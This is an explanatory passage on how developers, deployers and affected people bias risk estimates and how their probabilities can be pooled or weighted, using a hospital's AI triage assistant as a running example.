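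Toxicology also leaves plenty of room for such differences. When the Canadian scientists read the same table summarizing four animal studies on one chemical, only eight of them agreed with an official expert panel on all four. Women were more likely than men to see strong evidence of cancer, as were those who thought nuclear power posed a high risk to society. The scientists' technical judgments varied with characteristics that had little to do with the chemical.

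A scientist's field of research may explain part of what looks like an effect of employment. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Allowing for field, scientists in universities and in state or local government still saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

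The split between levels of government is informative because neither level was selling anything. The federal government was responsible for finding a permanent site for the country's nuclear waste, whereas a state might have to accept it. The split fits the idea that an employer's position, and not just profit, affects how its staff judge risk. But people who were already worried about nuclear power may have avoided federal nuclear work. Political outlook could also influence both a person's career and their sense of risk. Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups' concern about new technology was partly a substitute for broader criticism of American society.

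Negotiators outside the laboratory can show a similar bias when they choose evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other school districts were comparable to its own, and the answers showed a self-serving bias. Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered strategically and that the study was not an experiment. AI companies and their customers make a similar choice when they decide which tests or existing practices to compare a system with.

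### The Challenger estimates

After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

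The shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the expected number of losses is between one and two. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses is roughly one in a million. The managers' figure was therefore badly wrong, whereas the comparisons between toxicologists cannot show that either side was wrong.

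It is less clear why the managers' estimate was wrong. The launch schedule may have biased them, but they were also further from the hardware than the engineers and may have lacked information. Feynman wrote after the accident, and hindsight may have raised some of the engineers' estimates. He also found that the standards for certifying a shuttle as ready to fly tended to loosen over time. Each flight that returned safely despite a known fault could have made the fault seem acceptable, even to managers who never consciously traded safety for speed.

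Both groups belonged to the same programme, so "the developer's estimate" can hide a large disagreement. A hospital that asks its software supplier for one estimate may get the managers' figure. It could instead ask for separate estimates from the engineers who tested the software and the managers responsible for selling it.

### Pressures on developers and deployers

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that AI development teams have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating can delay a launch or require expensive safeguards. They also expect teams to accept more risk through a series of small decisions to go ahead. They base their argument on research into other kinds of organisations and provide no measurements of bias among AI staff.

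None of the experiments and employer surveys described above studied people who build AI. The closest evidence is the American survey in which AI experts at universities trusted companies less than AI experts at private companies did, but self-selection could explain that difference. Some safety researchers at the leading companies are also more pessimistic than most outsiders. Their job includes looking for danger, which might raise their estimates just as a sales job might lower them. A hospital should therefore not discount every estimate from a developer by the same amount. A direct test would be to give people the same safety file, assign them to act for the supplier, the hospital or the patients, and pay them for correctly predicting the results of a trial.

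Deployers can be biased towards underestimating or overestimating risk. A hospital that has already paid for a system, connected it to its records and trained its nurses may be reluctant to conclude that the system is unsafe. The money is a sunk cost, which the hospital cannot recover whatever it decides, so it should not affect whether the hospital continues. But the manager who approved the purchase may find that hard to accept. A manager who expects to take the blame for any injury, and little credit for shorter queues, may instead exaggerate the danger.

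Deployers also depend on what suppliers tell them. As Murphy and Matthews observe, a hospital may have clinicians who understand medical risk but not AI, and data specialists who understand AI but not medical risk. If the supplier's 1% is the first figure they see, it may act as an anchor, keeping their later estimates close to it. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment also saw their clients' valuations before giving their own, and the two were fairly strongly correlated (0.63). An agent's role still mattered after the researchers controlled for those valuations.

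The hospital could make its own estimate before reading the supplier's, but the auditor experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help much. Some auditors worked out the right accounting before deciding whether to accept the company's version, and others did so afterwards, but the order had no detectable effect on the bias. Both groups knew throughout whom they were supposed to be working for. This experiment and the one with agents both concern financial valuations, so they are indirect evidence about how hospitals treat a software supplier's claims.

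### Dread, distrust and the public

Affected people have biases too. They judge how common a risk is partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so memorable events can make a risk seem more common than it is. One widely reported death after a software error could raise a patients' panel's estimate of the risk far more than a thousand uneventful admissions would lower it.

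People also misjudge how much exposure matters. Neil and colleagues found that members of the public tended to treat chemicals as either safe or dangerous, with little regard for the dose. In a national sample, fewer than a quarter recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to develop cancer. This is a factual error that better information could correct, though some other answers may express values, such as a wish to keep all such chemicals out of food.

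From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and other psychologists studied how people perceive risk by asking them to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether people choose the exposure and can control it, whether the hazard could kill many people at once, and how well scientists understand it. The ratings mostly varied along two dimensions. One was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. The other was how new and poorly understood a hazard seemed. On this psychometric account, nuclear power could worry people more than activities that killed far more of them each year because death tolls were only part of what they meant by "risk".

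A triage assistant might score fairly high on both dimensions, because the technology is new and a patient in the waiting room may be unable to refuse it or even know it is there. But the account doesn't explain everything. Sjoeberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, reviewed research on nuclear waste and concluded that most theories of risk perception had low or modest explanatory power, especially for whether people found a risk acceptable. Attitudes and moral values seemed to matter more than the theories allowed.

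Distrust can be a reasonable response to past failures rather than a bias. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) traced part of the American public's fear of nuclear waste to old images of radioactivity and nuclear weapons. But the government had also mishandled radioactive waste at its own weapons facilities. People who remember such a failure have good reason to doubt the next official estimate, even if they cannot fault its calculations. Patients have similar reason to doubt a hospital that has dismissed their complaints.

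Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argued that the public is not irrational about risk, and that emotions and values also influence scientists, particularly at the limits of their expertise. On this view, control and consent are real features of a hazard, and people who consider them are not simply misjudging the number of deaths. Many experts evidently agree that consent matters, since only a third of the toxicologists in the Canadian survey thought society could impose even a very small risk on people without asking them.

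Lack of consent can make an injury harder to justify, but it does not make the injury more likely. If a patients' panel raises its estimate of the probability to 20% because it objects to the lack of consent, the figure will mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast. If the hospital then corrects the figure to 5%, it still has not dealt with the objection. Asking separately about likelihood and consent would let the panel state its objection without distorting the forecast.

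### Remedies

Some obvious remedies have done badly in tests. In Spamann's experiment, half the students in two of the semesters read a message asking the advocates to answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the message and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Babcock and colleagues report that telling people about the bias also failed in the lawsuit experiments. Those who were told expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

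Telling people their role later seems more promising. Pairs who read the lawsuit before learning their roles settled more often, though the replication's weaker result makes the size of the benefit uncertain. A developer's engineers already know who employs them, but a hospital could give outside reviewers the safety file and collect their estimates before telling them whether the supplier, the hospital or a patients' group commissioned the review.

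The best result came from having people list the weaknesses in their own case. In *Creating Convergence*, half of the pairs did this before negotiating, after reading that people in disputes often overlook such weaknesses. The average gap between their guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero. The share of pairs who settled rose from 65% to 96%, and their average legal costs fell by about half. Babcock and colleagues also reviewed other studies in which considering the opposite conclusion, or listing reasons against one's own answer, reduced several kinds of bias.

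The experiment had only 49 pairs, all business students, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the exercise takes little effort and is easy to adapt. The developer of the triage assistant would list ways its tests could have missed a dangerous fault. The hospital would list reasons its staff might fail to catch a bad ranking, or might be overestimating the danger. The patients' panel would list reasons the assistant might injure fewer people than it fears. Each party would then give its estimate.

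Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad guesses with 64 factors that an organisation can document. A team would record whether anyone had tested for bias and how often biased decisions had happened before, rather than estimate the chance of one. This leaves less room for wishful thinking in each answer. Someone still has to choose the factors and weight them, and the paper does not test whether the resulting scores are less biased.

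After listing weaknesses, many pairs of negotiators still gave quite different guesses, but the defendant was now about as likely as the plaintiff to give the higher one. Averaging the estimates tends to cancel errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the judges share, however many of them the hospital asks.

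## How can several probabilities be combined into one?

Careful questioning may still leave the hospital with estimates of 1%, 3% and 20%. It then needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. Statisticians had proposed many such rules by the 1980s, and Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed them in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a critique and annotated bibliography. No single rule has become standard. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the right choice depends on the purpose of the combined figure and on the information behind each estimate. All these rules combine beliefs about how likely a harm is, but they cannot determine whether people should accept it.

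### Three common rules

The most popular rule is the weighted average, also called the linear pool. With equal weights, it gives a triage risk of 8%. We keep the weights equal here because whether some judges deserve more weight is a separate question.

The logarithmic pool uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. With equal weights, the rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for three judges is the cube root of their product:

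pooled odds = ∛(0.0101 × 0.0309 × 0.25) = 0.0427

Odds of 0.0427 correspond to a probability of 0.0427 / 1.0427, or about 4.1%. The name comes from an equivalent method, averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The median is 3%, so with the hospital's limit of 5%, only the average blocks the triage assistant.

The choice between averaging and logarithmic pooling matters partly because risk limits are usually far below 50%, where the two rules can lead to different decisions. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that with two judges, both rules always give results on the same side of 50%, so a test that only checks whether a pooled forecast is above or below 50% can't distinguish them.

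The rules also react differently when one party changes its answer:

| Estimates (developer, hospital, patients) | Average | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 20% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 3% |
| 0.01%, 3%, 20% | 7.7% | 0.9% | 3% |
| 0%, 3%, 20% | 7.7% | 0% | 3% |
| 1%, 3%, 60% | 21.3% | 7.2% | 3% |

Under the logarithmic pool, a developer who says an outcome is impossible forces the result to zero, whatever the others think. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a "veto effect". Dietrich and List avoid it by allowing only probabilities above zero, but a tiny probability can lower the result nearly as much. For example, NASA's engineers estimated the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100, and its managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. The logarithmic pool of these estimates is about 1 in 3,100, and their average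 is about 1 in 200. The actual rate of losses was about 1 in 68.

The average has the opposite weakness, because one high estimate can decide the result. A patients' panel that puts the risk above 15% can block the assistant on its own, since a third of 15% is already 5%. Under the logarithmic pool, the panel would have to say about 32%. Random mistakes also tend to raise an average of small probabilities. If the true risk is 1%, a careless judge can overestimate it by 20 points but can't underestimate it by more than one. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that such errors push the average, but not the median, towards 50%.

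Using the median protects the hospital from a wild guess or a deliberate exaggeration, but the result doesn't reflect how extreme the outlying estimate is. The median would be 3% whether the patients said 20%, 60% or 99%.

### Merging events and learning from evidence

The hospital might ask about two kinds of serious injury separately, one from missed infections and one from missed strokes. Suppose no patient could suffer both, and the parties divide their totals like this:

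| | Missed infection | Missed stroke | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Hospital | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Patients | 2% | 18% | 20% |

Averaging each column gives 1.1% for infections and 6.9% for strokes, which add up to the same 8% as before. The linear pool is always consistent in this way when events are merged or split. The medians, 0.9% and 2.5%, add up to 3.4%, but the median of the totals is 3%. If the hospital applies the logarithmic pool to the three possible outcomes (infection, stroke and neither) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, the chance of an injury drops from 4.1% to 2.8%, even though no party has changed its total. If the parties disagree about how the total risk is split between harms, whoever writes the list of harms could therefore lower the figure by dividing the harms more finely.

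*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives a similar example in which two people both put the chance of a dry day at 50% but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool raises their shared 50% to about 51.5%.

The logarithmic pool is more consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose a trial at another hospital goes well, and all three parties agree that this result should cut their odds of an injury by 40%. If the hospital averages the original estimates and then adjusts the average, it gets 4.96%, which is under the limit. If each party adjusts its own estimate first, the average is 5.16%, which is over the limit. A supplier who knew this could hold back the trial result until the hospital had combined the estimates, a kind of manipulation that Dietrich and List warn about.

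The logarithmic pool gives 2.5% whether the odds are cut before or after pooling, because cutting every party's odds by 40% also cuts their geometric mean by 40%. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only pooling formula for which the order never matters. For a single yes-or-no question like this one, the order doesn't matter for the median either, because the adjustment doesn't change how the parties' estimates rank.

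Elkin and Pettigrew think the linear pool's failure may be excusable. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one much more confident than the other that a certain horse had won the day before. When both racegoers learn that it won, the more confident one seems to deserve more weight from then on. Adjusting the average gives that racegoer more weight, because it multiplies each judge's old weight by the probability that judge gave to the news. In the triage case, the developer expected a good trial more than the patients did, so its weight grows and the pooled risk falls.

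No rule has all these advantages. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pool both keeps any opinion that all the judges share and bases each event's pooled probability solely on their probabilities for that event. But unless one judge has all the weight, its result can depend on whether the judges' probabilities are pooled before or after they learn new evidence.

### What the estimates describe

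Tammet and colleagues describe different ways a set of estimates could have arisen and work out which formula for combining them gives the correct probability in each case.

Averaging is right when the estimates describe alternative situations and nobody knows which one applies. Suppose the risk is 1% if a doctor checks every ranking, 3% if a nurse does and 20% if nobody does. If the three arrangements are equally likely, the overall risk is 8%. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends averaging for someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know which to trust. The average is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%, so the two results again fall on opposite sides of a 5% limit.

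The parties might instead have had different failures in mind. The developer's 1% could be the chance that a software fault injures someone, the hospital's 3% the chance that tired staff do not catch a bad ranking, and the patients' 20% the chance that the assistant misjudges someone who describes their symptoms through an interpreter. The hospital wants to know the chance that at least one of these happens, which can't be lower than 20%. If the failures are independent, it is

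1 - (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.80) = 23.2%

All three common rules would then give an answer that is far too low. The hospital therefore needs to ask why the patients said 20% before it treats their estimate as an outlier. They may have thought of a failure that the others never considered, in which case the 1% and 3% estimates cover fewer dangers. The developer could test the assistant on interpreted conversations, and all three parties could then estimate the risk from the same, longer list of dangers. If the patients cannot describe such a failure, their high figure may come from dread or distrust, and the hospital has more reason to doubt it as a forecast.

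### Shared and separate evidence

Even when everyone has answered the same question, the hospital needs to know how much of their evidence overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The right pooled answer is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both.

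When judges have separate evidence, their combined probability should often be more extreme than the average. Extremizing makes this adjustment, commonly by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues calculate that for two well-calibrated judges who start from a probability of 50%, the right factor is 1 if they share all their evidence and 2 if they share none. When each judge had one shared and one private piece of evidence, the best single factor was 1.2, which still left some error.

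Harmful events are usually much rarer than 50%, so the starting point matters. For two judges with separate evidence and the same starting probability, or base rate, the formula is

pooled odds = (first judge's odds × second judge's odds) / base-rate odds

The division is necessary because both judges have already included the base rate in their estimates, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Suppose 1% of comparable systems seriously injure someone in a year. The hospital's staff and the patients' panel have separate reasons for concern about the hospital's system, and each puts the risk at 4%. The formula gives a combined risk of 14.7%, well over the 5% limit, even though each estimate is under it.

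Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that extremizing should move the pooled figure away from the base rate. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and the pooled figure should be higher than 30%. Some forecasters extremize by moving a figure towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which would have lowered the earlier figure of 4%.

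The base rate can matter more than the choice between the common rules. If the three triage estimates came from entirely separate evidence, the pooled risk would be about 16% with a base rate of 2%, but about 0.6% with a base rate of 10%. With the 2% base rate, the patients would have found strong signs of danger and the other two parties little to offset them. With the 10% base rate, the developer and the hospital would have found strong evidence of safety.

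Satopää and Ungar also prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not calibrated, even if every forecaster is. The average is too close to the base rate because it does not add the forecasters' information together. They argue that medians tend to have the same fault. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that uses two sources with separate evidence to decide which AI answers to send to human reviewers. When a review cost a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, averaging raised the avoidable cost by about 10% compared with the correct rule.

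These results do not justify extremizing every set of estimates. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the right amount of extremizing shrinks as judges share more information, and sometimes the pooled figure should become less extreme. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) concludes that a small push towards the extremes can hurt, though it is more likely to help.

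### Dependent judges and shared bias

The three parties in the triage example may have little separate evidence. If the hospital's staff and the patients' panel both relied on the supplier's test report, the three estimates are largely interpretations of the same test, and extremizing them would count that test three times.

Adding more judges with the same evidence can also distort an average. Suppose the supplier sends ten more engineers, who have read the same test report and all say 1%. With equal weights for all thirteen people, the average falls from 8% to 2.6%, and the hospital deploys the assistant although it has learned nothing new. First combining the engineers' answers into one estimate for the developer would prevent this.

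A simple formula shows how little dependent judges add. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, their average is as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.8, three judges are worth 1.15 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when sources depend on one another.

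Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If the supplier's test left out elderly patients and everyone's estimate is 4 points too low as a result, the average is 4 points too low as well. Extremizing may then make the error worse.

The median is particularly vulnerable to a bias shared by most of the judges, because the middle estimate usually comes from one of those judges. The developer may want the assistant to go ahead for the sale, and the hospital may want it for the shorter queues. If this has lowered both their estimates, the median of 3% is biased, and the patients, the only party without the bias, have no effect on it. The average gives the patients' estimate a third of the weight, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

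### Reporting the spread

A report that contains only the pooled figure hides how much the parties disagree. An average of 8% could come from estimates of 1%, 3% and 20%, or from three estimates of 8%. In the first case, two of the three parties think the assistant is safe enough, and the hospital could learn a lot by finding out why the third does not. In the second, all three agree that the assistant is over the limit.

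Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules that produce a range instead of a single probability. The simplest keeps every value between the lowest and highest estimates, which for the triage assistant gives a range of 1% to 20%. The 5% limit lies inside that range, so the decision depends on whose estimate the hospital believes or which formula it picks. If the estimates had run from 1% to 4%, the average, the logarithmic pool and the median would all have fallen below 5%, and the hospital would only have needed to check whether separate evidence justified a figure outside the range before deploying the assistant.

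A range does not show that two of the three estimates were near the bottom, and one careless judge can make it very wide. If the limit falls inside the range, the hospital still doesn't know what to do. It can avoid most of these problems by reporting each party's estimate alongside the pooled figure, with the rule used to pool them, the evidence each party used and the failures each had in mind. Anyone reviewing the decision could then see that the average put the assistant over the limit only because of the patients' 20%, and ask whether anyone had investigated why the patients' estimate was so high.

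## Should judges with a better record count for more?

A simple average gives the developer, the hospital and the patients equal weight, although one of them may be much better at estimating risks than the others. Suppose the hospital gave the developer a weight of 0.6, its own staff 0.3 and the patients' panel 0.1. The combined risk would be

0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.5%

instead of 8%, and the hospital would deploy the triage assistant. If the developer always had twice the staff's weight, the result would cross the 5% limit once the patients' weight passed about 18%. The weights decide the outcome, so the hospital needs a better reason for them than an impression of who sounds competent.

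Reputation is a poor guide to whose judgments are most accurate. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues studied predictions about the Great Barrier Reef in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. Some experts did better than their group's combined estimate, but years of experience, recommendations from colleagues and self-ratings did not predict which ones. The alternative is to test judges on questions with checkable answers and weight their judgments by the results.

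### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for giving more weight to judges with a better record is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

The organisers first write seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the judges do not know. In one American study of food poisoning, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a typical workshop. Ideally, the questions call for predictions about the subject of the study, with answers due shortly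 afterwards.

For each question, a judge gives a low, a middle and a high value, which divide the possible answers into four bands. The judge should choose the values so that they believe the truth has a 5% chance of being in the lowest band, a 45% chance of being in each of the two middle bands and a 5% chance of being in the highest.

The first score, statistical accuracy, measures calibration. Let *M* be the number of seed questions and *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares of true answers that fell in each band. The mismatch between the judge's probabilities and the results is

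*D* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

where an empty band adds nothing. For a perfectly calibrated judge, *D* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches get by chance. The accuracy score is the probability, on that curve, of a mismatch at least as large as *D*. With ten seed questions, a judge whose bands catch one, four, four and one of the true answers scores 0.83, the highest score possible. A judge whose ranges are too narrow, so that the bands catch three, two, two and three, scores about 0.002.

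Judges could do well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so a second score, information, rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the judges' answers, stretches it by 10% at each end and works out what fraction of it each of a judge's bands covers. If those fractions are *r*₁ to *r*₄, the score is

*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

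and the judge's information score is the average over all the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1.

A judge's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that accuracy reaches a cut-off, α:

weight ∝ accuracy × information if accuracy ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

Accuracy dominates the product because it often varies by a factor of thousands within a panel. Information varies much less, from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in earlier studies. A judge therefore can't make up for badly wrong ranges by narrowing them. To choose the cut-off α, the analyst tries several values, pools the remaining judges' answers each time, scores each pooled result on the seed questions as if it came from another judge, and keeps the value that scores best.

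These invented scores would produce the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Hospital | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Patients | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Requiring an accuracy score of at least 0.2 would exclude the patients and lower the combined risk from 3.5% to 1.7%. Requiring 0.4 would leave only the developer's estimate of 1%. Yet all three parties meet the usual minimum of 0.05, and Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences above that level. They give the example of two experts who answered ten questions identically, except that one got four of the middle values exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the model counts an exact match as falling in the lower band.

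The triage estimates also don't quite fit the model, which is for quantities on a continuous scale, such as the percentage of patients whom the assistant ranks too low. The hospital asked for the probability of a single event. Cooke proposed a version for such probabilities, but analysts rarely use it, and it needs many more seed questions. Asking for the number of serious injuries in a year would not help much either. Hemming and colleagues advise against using the model for counts that are often zero, because a judge whose middle value is zero cannot give a lower number. The hospital could base the parties' weights on how well they estimate percentages, then apply those weights to the 1%, 3% and 20%. That assumes people who are good at one task are good at the other, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect it.

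### Tests against equal weights

The model also assumes that judges who do well on the seed questions will do well on the questions that matter. Researchers can seldom check this directly, because experts are consulted when the answers aren't available. Instead, they use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. They set the performance weights on 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20% and repeated this for every possible split. They scored each pooled result by multiplying its accuracy and information scores. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally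 good, a result at least that one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand. Performance weights did better in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, so testing on fresh questions matters.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of them. About three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, which is a good reason not to accept an expert's stated confidence without checking it.

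Performance weights had the advantage because they gave much narrower, and so more informative, ranges. On fresh questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A narrower range helps the hospital if it falls clearly on one side of the 5% limit. If the hospital mainly fears a rare disaster, it may prefer the wider range and slightly better calibration of equal weights.

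Weighting does less for single best guesses. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one: averaging the experts' middle values, pooling their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the middle value of the result, and doing the same with performance weights. The typical error of the plain average was 1.65 times the error of pooling with performance weights and 1.46 times the error of pooling with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling them, and performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%. In the ground beef question, the average of the 48 experts' middle values was 533, while both pooled distributions had a middle value close to the true value of 200.

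Differences in scores could also be luck, since an expert may be tired that day or the seed questions may happen to suit one person. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times for each study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones, but they did not. For example, the average accuracy score was above the shuffled panels' median in 42 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would give about half. The researchers still estimate that luck could explain the differences in roughly a fifth of the panels.

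Even where the differences are real, the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible splits of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the analyst held back. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights. Economists have a similar problem with forecasts of growth and inflation, where a simple average often beats more elaborate weights, partly because of errors in estimating the weights. A triage panel with three parties and a dozen seed questions would have the same problem.

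### Clemen's objections

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen asked whether the model rewards experts for reporting their honest beliefs on each question, and how well it performs on questions not used to set the weights.

To illustrate the first worry, suppose a judge knows a subject so well that all ten true answers fall inside her ranges, five on each side of her middle values. She scores 0.55, because a calibrated judge should miss about one answer in ten. She would score 0.83 if she deliberately placed one range too high and another too low. The model rewards honesty only over many questions.

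Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from getting a good combined distribution. In his example, two forecasters use the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and each gives every probability on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on days with a forecast above it. A quadratic score, which rates each forecast separately by its squared error and rewards honesty on each one, gives the second forecaster the better result, 0.835 against 0.665. Cooke considers this a fault in the score because the second forecaster is very poorly calibrated. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use those forecasts to predict the rain perfectly. A hospital that mainly wants to tell dangerous systems from safe ones might also prefer the second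 forecaster, so which judge has the better record can depend on the score used.

The early evidence on Clemen's second question was mixed. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing answer. According to Cooke, performance weights did better in 9 of Clemen's 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke split the seed questions in half in each of 13 studies that had at least 16, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of those 26 comparisons.

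Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80%, the other gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their average 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted probability of tails drops to 32%. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so every prediction gives the removed result a probability below 50%.

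This convincingly explains why Clemen's test was too pessimistic. Still, most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who know the method well but also have an interest in its success. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, used the one-at-a-time test and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those produced by the model's standard software.

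The reef study found a smaller gain from performance weighting and drew more cautious conclusions. Hemming and colleagues had 58 experts in eight groups answer 13 questions about events such as coral bleaching, then waited for the monitoring data. Only 23 of the experts reached an accuracy score of 0.05. For the typical group, the best version of performance weighting raised the combined score from 0.41 to 0.60. The median accuracy score was the same as with equal weights, and the gain again came from narrower ranges. The researchers set and tested the weights on the same questions, so the gain may be overstated, and they stress that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve the result in any given case.

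They also found the seed questions hard to write because, although the reef is closely monitored, few events would give an answer within three to six months. There may be even fewer for a new AI system.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The studies described so far cover subjects such as food safety and ice sheets. For AI, the most useful record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics between June and October 2022. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

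Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
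| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One way to weight forecasters is by the probability they gave to what actually happened. Multiplying the four probabilities for each group would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But that treats the four results as independent, when they all reflect AI systems improving faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one seed question than to four. A supplier's safety tests can have the same weakness, because twenty seed questions about one test set are little evidence of how well a judge would do on anything else.

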